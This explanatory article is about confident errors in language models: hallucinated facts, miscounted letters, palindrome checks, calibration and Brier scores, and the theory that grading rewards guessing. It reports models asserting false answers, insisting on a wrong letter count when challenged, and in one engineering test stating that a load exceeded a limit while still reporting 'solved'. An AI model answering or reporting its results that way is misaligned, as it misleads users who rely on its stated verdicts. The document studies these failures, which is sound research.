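# Confident Errors in Language Models: Factual Claims, Palindromes, Quotations and Other Checkable Answers

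## Confident errors and how they are measured

A confident error is a false statement that a language model makes with no sign of doubt or with high stated confidence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not the content is true, so readers can rarely tell from the tone which statements are false.

Some of these errors concern facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007.

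Other errors concern the form of a text. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2025) asked it how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". The model answered three, when the correct answer is two, and repeated its answer when he objected, in chatty replies full of "Exactly" and "Nope". One of Healy's students also tried and got the correct answer.

Both questions have a single right answer that anyone can look up or count. Each wrong answer was worded just as a right one would have been. Asking again or asking another model might have exposed the error, but a person who asks only once doesn't see those other answers.

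Newer models still make confident errors. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described a steel beam under a load it could not carry. Anthropic's Opus 5 accepted 19 of the 20 overloaded beams, though it calculated the collapse load correctly when asked only for that. In some replies, it stated that the load exceeded the limit but still reported the status "solved". Its successor, Opus 5.5, rejected all 20.

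### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model receives text only as numbers, each representing a token, a unit of text that is often several letters long. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, give the example of "cat", which ChatGPT receives as one number rather than three letters. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found an average of about 3.2 characters per token in English words, so the model mostly has no direct access to a word's spelling.

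The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The randomness is one reason two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

Models gain this ability in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in each passage. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post on the Kalai paper, points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model has to learn the difference from patterns, and some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern.

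Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well write more questions instead of answering. A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it good answers, then score answers it writes itself and adjust it toward the high-scoring ones. Much of a chatbot's direct, helpful manner comes from this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring also rewards guessing over saying "I don't know".

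The false answers are commonly called hallucinations, meaning plausible but false or unsupported statements that a language model produces. Definitions differ on whether the model must express confidence. OpenAI's post first describes hallucinations as cases where a model confidently gives an untrue answer, and a few lines later as plausible but false statements. A wrong date after "I'm not sure, but" is a hallucination only under the second description, and it is not a confident error.

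People have also objected to the word itself. The programmer Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argued for the blunter "lie". Critics replied that lying takes intent, which a program lacks. Willison agreed, but he thought a clear warning mattered more than exact terms, and that the psychiatric term "confabulate" made programs sound no less human. He may have been right about public warnings, but "lie" is a poor term for measurement, because comparing an answer with the truth can establish an error but not intent.

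### Factual claims and formal checks

Whether a factual claim is true depends on the world, so a model needs knowledge from training, a document or a search result to answer correctly. When it has none of these, the best it can do is give an abstention, an answer that declines to commit.

A formal check is a question whose answer follows from the given text by a fixed rule, such as how many b's are in "blueberry". The model needs a procedure but no further information, so missing information can't justify an "I don't know", though that answer can still be more honest than a wrong guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

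Researchers who study hallucination make a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, as the wrong count of Ds does, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The same question can fall into either category depending on what material the model is given. When a model is asked whether a sentence appears in a certain book, its answer is a factual claim if it has only the title, but a formal check if the prompt includes the full text.

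Formal checks are convenient for research because a short program can compute the right answers, with no need for a reference work that may itself be wrong. The palindrome is a good example. A palindrome reads the same backwards as forwards, but for phrases that definition needs a normalisation rule:

1. Ignore case, spaces and punctuation.
2. Compare the first remaining letter with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on inward.
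3. If every pair matches, the string is a palindrome. One mismatch is enough to rule it out.

Ignoring case, spaces and punctuation, "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" has 21 letters. Checking that it is a palindrome takes ten comparisons, since the c in the middle doesn't need to be compared with another letter. If "Panama" is changed to "Panema", the third comparison fails because a doesn't match e. The changed string is a near miss, meaning that it looks much like the famous palindrome but fails the check because of a small change. The question has to include the rule, because under a strict character-by-character reading the original also fails, at the first comparison, where a capital A is compared with a lowercase one.

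### Four things called confidence

The word "confident" has at least four senses in this field, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

The plainest sign of confidence is assertive wording, such as "Yes, that is a palindrome" rather than "it might be". Researchers often have a second language model score how assertive the wording is. The scoring prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a scale from 0.0 for hesitant language to 1.0 for language that leaves no room for doubt, and it ranks "almost certain" above "very good chance". Such a score doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be right.

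A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "95% sure". According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), early work trained GPT-3 to give figures like "61%" with its answers, and later work asked for them in the prompt. Phrases can express numerical confidence too if the prompt assigns them ranges. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models chose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). A model generates the stated number token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number matches the model's accuracy.

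Confidence can also mean the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If a check calls for one word and the model computes 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", its confidence in "Yes" is 0.9, whatever its tone. This confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives longer answers lower scores, so some of the methods in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) correct for length. A correct answer may also have several wordings that split the probability among them.

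Finally, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If nine answers in ten are "yes", the agreement is 90%. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the idea is that a confident model should give stable answers. But stable answers can still be wrong. In a small test for *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers for each question. All three extra answers agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

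A model can be confident in one sense but not another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It replied with 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each reply was assertive, giving a date with no hedge, but no two matched. Across 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak association, on average, between the confidence a model states and the confidence in its computed probabilities.

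### Measuring verdicts

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor summary of a yes-or-no test because it combines two abilities that should be measured separately. One is saying yes to strings that have the property being tested, and the other is saying no to strings that lack it.

True-positive rate = palindromes the model calls palindromes ÷ all palindromes

True-negative rate = other strings the model calls non-palindromes ÷ all other strings

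Suppose a model judges 100 strings, half of them palindromes, with these results:

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Other strings | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The model's accuracy at identifying palindromes is 58%. Its true-positive rate is 96%, but its true-negative rate is only 20%, because it answers yes in 88 of 100 cases. Those yes answers are correct 48 times, or 55%, which is barely better than chance. Its no answers are more reliable, with 10 of 12 correct. A test that used only real palindromes would give the model a score of 96% and miss its bias toward yes.

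Accuracy also depends on the mix of items, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. At the same two rates, this model would score 88% on 1,000 strings if 900 were palindromes, but 28% if only 100 were.

Real models can be biased towards either answer. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, recognised 43% of English palindromes and correctly rejected 96.5% of the other words. Its accuracy of about 70% hid a strong bias towards answering no. In Yang and Wang's test, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beam problems, but it also raised false alarms on 18 of 38 valid problems about beams and spinning disks.

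### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, 80% of the answers a language model gives at 80% confidence should be right.

To measure the shortfall, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

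Calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the accuracy in that bin and cₖ the average confidence. A calibration error of zero is perfect. If the model in the example attached "95% sure" to each yes, all 88 answers would fall into one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.55. The calibration error would be about 0.40, and because confidence exceeds accuracy, the model would be overconfident by about 40 percentage points.

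Real models can show gaps of that size. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidence and token probability on the same answers. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, got 16% right, with a calibration error of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability. Both were poorly calibrated, but stated confidence was much worse.

Low calibration error does not make a model useful, though. If the example model changed its "95%" to "55%", its error on those 88 answers would fall almost to zero, and a user would still have no way to tell the good yeses from the bad. The Brier score catches this better, because it compares each confidence with the outcome of that one answer:

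Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.9025 and a right one scores 0.0025. The 88 yeses average 0.41 at "95% sure" and 0.25 at "55% sure". A model would also get 0.25 by writing "50%" beside every answer. To do better than that, it has to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

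The Brier score works for any confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so it can also compare methods of estimating confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement across samples had a better Brier score than the model's stated confidence, but it took about ten times as much computation.

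## Theory: why training leads models to guess

Most tests of language models, unlike the Brier score, penalize a confident wrong answer no more than a hesitant one. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why chatbots keep guessing after post-training. They trace the guessing to pretraining, and argue mathematically that a model that closely matches its training text will generate some false statements, even if the text contains none.

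### From judging statements to generating them

The proof links two tasks, generating statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. It starts from a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and the other E are errors. The model gives every statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.

The same model can also serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture. Half of the mixture comes from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half consists of errors picked at random. The share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong is its misjudgement rate. They prove that

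Error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when a question has many wrong answers for each right one. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text they make up.

The factor of 2 arises because errors fill half the test mixture, so each error makes up 1/(2E) of it. If the judge accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its share of the mixture. The rest of the proof covers valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects. If these make up much of the training text and δ is small, the model must put nearly as much probability on rejected statements as a whole. The valid ones among them can hold only a little of this probability, at most 1/E each, so most of it falls on errors.

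The theorem's lower bound can be very close to the true error rate, as a birthday example shows. Suppose the plausible statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model, having learned nothing about the date, gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the mixture, so the misjudgement rate is 1/2. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The true rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.73%.

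The assumption that training text contains no errors is unrealistic but harmless, since errors in real text should only add to the model's own. The assumption that δ is small matters more. It should hold for a well-trained base model, because if the model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its fit to the training text. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it compares the model with its training text, whereas calibration usually means how well confidence matches accuracy.

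### Facts that appear only once

The theorem doesn't give the judge's error rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate it by counting the training statements about facts that appear only once.

Suppose a training text has ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give another person's, and the last two each give the birthday of someone mentioned nowhere else, so the once-only share is 20%. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, because this happens only when you remove one of the last two. The once-only share therefore estimates how often the next birthday will belong to someone new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and statisticians use it to gauge how much of a population a sample has missed.

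When a question concerns somebody new, the model has nothing to go on. If it gives dates as often as its training text does, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. With s for the once-only share, N for the number of training statements and E for the number of wrong answers to each question, the bound is

Hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms lower that minimum slightly. With 100 million birthday statements and δ at zero, 2/E is about 0.5 percentage points and the next term is about 1.5, which leaves a minimum of 18%. They also prove that some training method keeps the rate to about 20.1% in this case with δ still at zero, so the minimum is close to the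 lowest rate that training can achieve. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, which puts the bound below zero and makes it uninformative.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier bound of this kind in 2024, for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. The 2025 paper adds both. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

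Bibliographic references fit this theory less well. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, in CVs, on web pages and in other works' reference lists, so the share that appears only once in the training data should be low. Yet models have often invented references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but rarity can't be the whole explanation for false facts. The *Nature* version suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

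### Models that do not fit the task

A model can also fail on a question that has a clear pattern, because it can't represent the pattern or hasn't learned it. Let b be the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of a given type can reach, however it is trained. For questions with one right answer among C choices, and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove that

Error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × b

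One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and b is 1/2. With C = 2, the error rate is at least 1/2. More training data would not help, because "She" and "He" fall outside the two words the model uses.

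Kalai and colleagues' modern example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling out the word, but DeepSeek-V3, which receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), got it wrong. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than V3, with some answers as high as 7. Assuming that V3 and R1 had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues infer that V3 is a poor model for the task. They allow that unfamiliar questions may also play a part. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers one word and two models that differ in more than whether they write out their steps.

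### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

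Of ten widely used tests, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real chat requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that grading *causes* models to guess also assumes that developers choose data, methods and models by these scores. That is plausible, since a company that releases a more cautious model may drop down the rankings, but the evidence is indirect. On the SimpleQA question set, for instance, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

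### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a threshold t, take t/(1 − t) points off for a wrong answer, and tell the model so in the question. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

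For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. At 70%, it loses 0.2. The same answers fare very differently as the penalty rises:

| Threshold t | Penalty | Average score at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
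|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

For a yes-or-no check, the threshold t has to be above 0.5 to discourage random guessing. A coin toss is right half the time, so on average it scores the same as abstaining at t = 0.5 and loses a full point at t = 0.75.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. They also suggest building penalties into the popular tests instead of adding more tests for hallucination, which they expect would have little influence beside the popular ones.

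The *Nature* version tests this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It adds a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, with no scoring rule in the question, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, though, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain did not come from abstention.

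Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by never answering. The derivation assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right, and these scores suggest that the four models often couldn't, or didn't act on the estimate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains appropriately when the question states a scoring rule may still guess in ordinary conversation. Another approach is to reward calibrated confidence during training.

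### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

In OpenAI's post on the paper, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Several writers have called it inevitable, and the pretraining theorem can look like a proof of that, but the paper gives a simple counterexample of a program that never hallucinates. The program has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

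The theorem allows for this through δ. Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday half the time and says "I don't know" the other half. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Used as a judge, it accepts only that statement and rejects the right date. The right date makes up a quarter of the test mixture, so the misjudgement rate is 1/4, and twice that is 1/2. But the model gives a probability of 1 to a statement that makes up only half the training text, so δ is also 1/2 and the bound is about zero.

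So the theorem also covers a base model that abstains as often as its training text does. Asked about a stranger, such a model would still give a date about half the time, and nearly all of those dates would be wrong. For the same reason, adding some "I don't know" statements to the training text would not solve the problem. The model has to learn in post-training to abstain more often than that text does.

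Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either generate some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. The fixed list of questions and answers avoids errors, but it can do almost nothing that people want from a chatbot.

### Questions where nothing is missing

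The pretraining argument applies only partly to formal checks. The once-only bound doesn't apply, because a model can check a string it has never seen by following the rule. The main theorem also gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no verdict. With one right answer and one wrong one, V/E is 1, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 even for a judge that is wrong half the time.

The result about unsuited models does apply. For two choices, it reduces to an error rate of at least b. This is close to restating the problem, which is that if no model of a given type can tell right verdicts from wrong ones, such models will give wrong verdicts. Using the result to predict errors on palindromes requires first finding b for palindromes, through either experiments or a theory of what the model can compute.

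The grading argument applies fully to palindromes, since a test that gives no credit for "I can't tell" rewards guessing. This explains why a model that hasn't worked out the answer gives one anyway, but not why it failed to work it out. Web search helps with many factual questions but not with palindromes, and Kalai and colleagues make the same point about letter counting.

### Detecting hallucinations automatically

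In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked when a second program, a detector, could in principle catch a language model's false statements. They assumed a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector isn't told which world is the real one. It receives true statements from that world one at a time, and it can check whether the language model is able to produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer to whether the model hallucinates is always right.

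They prove that a detector can do this only if it could also identify which world is real, an old problem in learning theory that has no solution for most lists of worlds. For example, suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model can produce every whole number. At first the detector receives only 1, over and over. The limit may be 1, in which case the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates". Then 2 starts to appear. The limit may now be 2, so the detector must eventually output "hallucinates" again. If the numbers keep rising this way forever, there was no limit and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict.

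Statements labelled as false remove the difficulty. The detector can assume that the model is sound until it meets a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually meet it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that these labels make detection possible for every list of worlds their setting allows. They see this as support for training on human feedback, which marks bad answers as well as good ones.

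Both results concern what happens eventually, with no limit on time or computing power, so they can't be used to predict how well a real detector will do after a million examples. The negative result also depends on not knowing which statements are true, but we can check a palindrome by applying the rule.

### Comparing letters that are far apart

A model's design affects what it can compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw information from the tokens before it. To recognise a palindrome, the model has to compare pairs of letters, each pair a different distance apart.

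A transformer that gives a single answer without writing out steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, according to an earlier proof described in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026). A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Checking palindromes is in this class, because a circuit can compare all the pairs of letters at once and then check that every pair matched. For inputs of one fixed length, transformers can approximate any mapping from one sequence to another. No theorem of this kind therefore rules out a transformer correctly judging the 21 letters of "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

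It is harder to predict whether a model that has learned the task on short strings will get longer ones right. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) addresses this using C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. If a C-RASP program exists for a task, an idealised training process on short inputs will yield a transformer that also handles longer ones. If no program exists, this guarantee does not apply, and experiments suggest that models tend to fail on longer inputs.

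Palindromes are a problem for C-RASP, a programming language based on counting. The strings abba and abab each have two a's and two b's, so a simple count can't tell them apart. Programs can recover some of the order by counting in stages, but *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that no C-RASP program recognises palindromes, even if it can write out intermediate steps. Such steps do allow C-RASP to solve parity, the question of whether a string has an even number of 1s, which it can't solve in a single answer.

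The obstacle disappears if the model also gets information about the relative positions of tokens. Jiang and colleagues prove that written-out steps are then enough for any computation a computer can carry out, and that the guarantee for longer inputs still holds. Their formal version of this information is more general than the position schemes in many real models. For two common schemes, RoPE and ALiBi, Kraus and colleagues expect written-out steps to carry over to longer inputs only on problems within TC⁰, as long as the set of symbols is fixed. This limit doesn't exclude palindromes, which are in TC⁰. Jiang and colleagues' negative result doesn't cover these schemes, because it concerns programs with no position information at all. Neither result settles what written-out steps can guarantee for palindromes in a model that uses RoPE or ALiBi.

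The form of the steps matters too. Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to carry out any computation on longer inputs if every position has its own label, which they call a signpost, and the steps record each change of value in a suitable way. For a palindrome, this would mean numbering the letters so that the model can look up letters 3 and 19 by number instead of by distance. They didn't test palindromes, but on parity and two other tasks, small transformers trained from scratch failed on longer inputs without signposts and did better with them.

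Large models with ordinary pretraining have a related weakness in copying text backwards. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024, to copy strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits forwards or backwards. They put spaces between the characters to make each one its own token, so the results can't be explained by tokens that hide the spelling. C-RASP predicts that the two directions are equally hard, but every model copied forwards better than backwards. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, because ordinary text gives a model far more practice at continuing a passage than at reversing one.

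Extra training on the task removed such gaps only where the theory guarantees success on longer inputs. For copying, the guarantee covers only strings in which no character repeats. Palindromes don't qualify, because every letter outside the middle appears again on the other side.

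## Palindromes, letter counts and other exact checks

A language model can correctly identify a palindrome without comparing any letters if its training text included the answer. In March 2024 the writer David Weinberger asked ChatGPT to confirm that "2002", a 2,002-word story by Nick Montfort and William Gillespie, is a palindrome, which it is. ChatGPT did so, apparently from the title alone, and again after Weinberger supplied the whole text, as he recounts in *chatGPT knows its letters* on Joho the Blog.

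Both answers were right, but neither shows that a check took place. Comparing the letters of a 2,002-word story takes thousands of steps, but a model can agree that the story is a palindrome without doing so, because people who write about it call it one.

Weinberger also tried "mom bird rib taco cat taco cat bird rib mom", which ChatGPT correctly identified as a palindrome. After he changed the first "taco" to "tackle", it correctly answered no and pointed to the error. Google returned no results for the original phrase, so these answers are better evidence that ChatGPT compared letters than its answers about "2002" are. But the phrase strings together ready-made palindromes such as "taco cat", and the altered version puts "tackle cat" right beside "taco cat", so a model could spot the odd word out without comparing letters. Weinberger didn't try changing one word in the middle of "2002",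 which would have been a harder test.

In 2024 the blogger Demian Ferreiro asked GPT-4o for some Spanish pangrams, sentences that use every letter of the alphabet. The model defined the term correctly and, after a failed first attempt, quoted a well-known pangram. Ferreiro then asked for one that wasn't already on the internet. The model wrote a sentence about a jovial penguin and stated that it had every letter, but H, K and W were missing.

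When Ferreiro asked which three letters were missing, GPT-4o listed the alphabet and answered H, K and S, although the sentence has an S in "su". It then offered a new sentence that had no Q, and again claimed that it used every letter. Its attempt at a sentence with every letter except S included the word "exquisito", which has an S. Ferreiro notes that a one-line program can test for a pangram. He suggests that the model had learned what people write around pangrams, including the claim that the sentence is one, without learning how to check it. His explanation fits the model's success with the famous pangram and its failure with new ones, but a single conversation can't rule out others.

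Zimmerman and colleagues tried short strings in 2023, including rearrangements of RADAR and OHIO. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in a table for 14 strings. ChatGPT got 11 of the palindrome verdicts right and GPT-4 got 13. They then talked with GPT-4 about a number sequence based on the holes in written digits, and asked again with a slightly different prompt. This time it got 12 right. The errors all fell on three strings:

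| String | Palindrome? | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4, after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DARAR | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DARAD | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OIHIO | Yes | No | Yes | No |

DARAR is not a palindrome, because it starts with D and ends with R. But it has exactly the same letters as RADAR, while DARAD doesn't. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have judged the strings by their closeness to RADAR. In the later conversation, GPT-4 corrected its one error but made two others. Each setting produced only one answer per string, so some of these changes may be due to the usual randomness in a chatbot's replies.

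### Checking a famous palindrome

People have quoted "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" so often that a model's "yes" reveals almost nothing about how it reached the verdict. A near miss is more informative. If "camel" replaces "canal", the sentence still has 21 letters and still begins and ends the same way. The first seven of the ten comparisons succeed as before, but the eighth and ninth now fail:

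| Comparison | Letter positions | With "canal" | With "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 and 15 | l, l | l, l |
| 8 | 8 and 14 | a, a | a, e |
| 9 | 9 and 13 | n, n | n, m |
| 10 | 10 and 12 | a, a | a, a |

A model that judges by the sentence's general look, or compares only a few letters at each end, will accept the camel version. Even a correct "no" could come from recognising that the famous sentence has a different word there. To rule that out, a test also needs unpublished palindromes and near misses.

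Tokens make the comparison harder for a model than it is on paper. The eighth comparison sets the third letter of "plan" against the fourth letter of "canal". If each word reaches the model as one token, the input contains a number for each word and no letters. The model must have learned how both tokens are spelled, and must work out that these two letters are equally far from the two ends of the sentence. Changing "canal" to "camel" then changes one number in the input, and nothing about the new number shows that two letters differ.

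A model also has to learn the same spelling many times. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows how GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the word "strawberry". In lower case it becomes "str", "aw" and "berry", but in capitals after an apostrophe it becomes "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY". The paper's list of variants, which differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation, uses 22 different tokens, and the model has to connect them all with one word.

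### Six exact tasks and eight open models

SyntaxBench, which Larni and colleagues released in October 2026, tests palindromes alongside five other exact tasks. It covers eight models that anyone can download, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning mode. Every question came with no, one or four worked examples. This table gives the best score on each task with four examples:

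| Task | What the model must find | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length | The number of characters in a string | 100% | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Letter search | Whether a string contains a given letter | 99.9% | Nemotron-Cascade-2 |
| Palindrome | Whether a string reads the same both ways | 99.4% | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Longest string | The longest string in a list | 99.8% | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
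| Edit distance | The fewest single-letter changes that turn one string into another | 89.0% | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Text by position | The text between two character positions in a document | 6.75% | GPT-OSS-20B |

For the first five tasks, half the material is English words and half is random letters. The random strings match the lengths of English words, so a difference between the two halves can't come from length alone. The palindrome task has 800 strings, 200 each of English palindromes, other English words, random palindromes and other random strings. The models answered with randomness switched off, and any reply without a readable answer counted as wrong.

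The results for each class of string show a strong lean towards answering "no". Without examples, Qwen3.5-2B missed 114 of 200 English palindromes and wrongly accepted 7 of 200 other words. Gemma4-31B, a Google model about 15 times larger, missed 63 of the palindromes and correctly rejected all of the other words.

Reasoning mode did not reliably help. With four examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% in ordinary mode and 88.6% in reasoning mode. The drop came entirely from real palindromes, as the true-positive rate fell from 90.75% to 77.25% while the true-negative rate rose slightly, from 99.75% to 100%. Larni and colleagues compared the two modes string by string, and their figures imply that ordinary mode alone was right on 55 strings and reasoning mode alone on 2, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

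With no examples, however, reasoning mode raised the same model's score from 91.9% to 95.5%, so the results don't show that writing out steps generally harms palindrome checks. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds variation to a task the model already does well, but that doesn't explain why the effect reverses without examples. The examples pair each question with a bare answer, which may discourage a model from working through the letters. This is a guess, and the two modes also differ in prompt format and reply length.

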